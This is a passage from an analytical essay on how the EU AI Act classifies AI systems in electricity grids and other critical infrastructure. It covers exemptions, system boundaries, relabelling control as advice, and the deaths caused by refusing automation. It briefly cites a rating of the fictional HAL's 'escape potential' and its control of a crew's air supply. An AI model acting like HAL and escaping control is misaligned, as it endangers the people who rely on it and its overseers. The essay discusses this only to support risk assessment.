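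The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, excludes software that forecasts electricity demand, because other systems handle the core safety functions. It also excludes forecasts of grid imbalances because their link to any harm is indirect, although it acknowledges that an error in them "can affect grid stability". The forecaster in the table would therefore be exempt from the duties. This approach spares many harmless tools from heavy regulation, but it assumes that the other safety systems will work, just as the most optimistic analyst assumed that the nuclear plant's backup cooling would work.

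Some of the distinctions are hard to follow. One example of a high-risk system detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as grid stability, while an example of a system that is not high-risk detects them for a human operator to check. The Act also describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this could exclude a controller that the grid can't run without, which is the kind that most needs scrutiny.

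### Boundaries, new connections and control under another name

Two careful assessors can disagree about where a system ends. The worst failure of a forecaster is a wrong number if the system is only the program, but a blackout if it includes the control room. Williams and Yampolskiy accept that people could argue about such boundaries indefinitely, and advise repeating the analysis with several of them. The assessor should then use the worst result, unless a physical separation justifies a smaller boundary. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft similarly assesses linked AI systems as a whole, to prevent companies from avoiding the rules by splitting a system up.

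Assessors can also disagree about what the AI is like. Williams and Yampolskiy rated HAL's escape potential at level 2 based on the whole story, but at level 0 based on what the crew knew beforehand, because its engineers had called it perfectly safe. HAL's control of the air supply was the same in both ratings. This is a good reason to give more weight to what a system is connected to than to its developer's account of how it will behave.

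An approval can become outdated if someone adds a connection later. Suppose a grid company starts sending the forecaster's output straight to a program that turns power stations on and off. Under the Commission's draft, a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the original provider's duties. But McCann FitzGerald notes that high-risk systems already in use before December 2027 are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the company could argue that it had changed only where the output went. A regulator could prevent such unassessed connections by approving a list of recipients along with the software. Adding a recipient would require a new assessment, and network equipment could block the output from going anywhere else.

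Companies also have a reason to describe control as advice, since advisory systems usually face lighter rules. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* reports that under the draft, human involvement does not remove high-risk status. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't remove it either if the provider's marketing promotes the high-risk use. For products such as household gas appliances, classification also depends on what a failure could cause. According to Mondaq, the draft covers software that improves a gas appliance's combustion, even if the maker says its purpose is efficiency, because a failure could cause an explosion or release carbon monoxide.

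The provider's stated purpose counts for more for infrastructure, so the maker of a grid program may have more room to relabel its software than the maker of a boiler. Regulators could apply the failure test to both. They could also require a company that claims its system only advises to show that its staff reject bad advice, by testing them with deliberately wrong recommendations.

### The people harmed by refusing automation

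The hardest objection is that keeping people in control also leads to deaths. Suppose a fast grid controller would prevent local power cuts that kill five people a year, but would cause one extra regional blackout per century, killing 200. The blackouts would kill two people a year on average, so an assessor who rejects the controller because of its largest possible harm accepts three more deaths a year overall.

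Designers can often keep most of the benefit while limiting the possible harm. If the controller could switch lines only within physically separate districts, it might still prevent four of the five deaths without being able to cause a regional blackout. That would be better than either the unrestricted controller or no controller. The comparison should always include a restricted version like this, as well as conventional automation.

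If no such version is possible, the criteria don't determine whether to install the controller. Someone who cares only about average harm would install it, while someone who shares Perrow's particular concern about catastrophes might not. An assessor who refuses it should say openly that more people will die in ordinary power cuts, because those deaths will never appear in a report on AI accidents.
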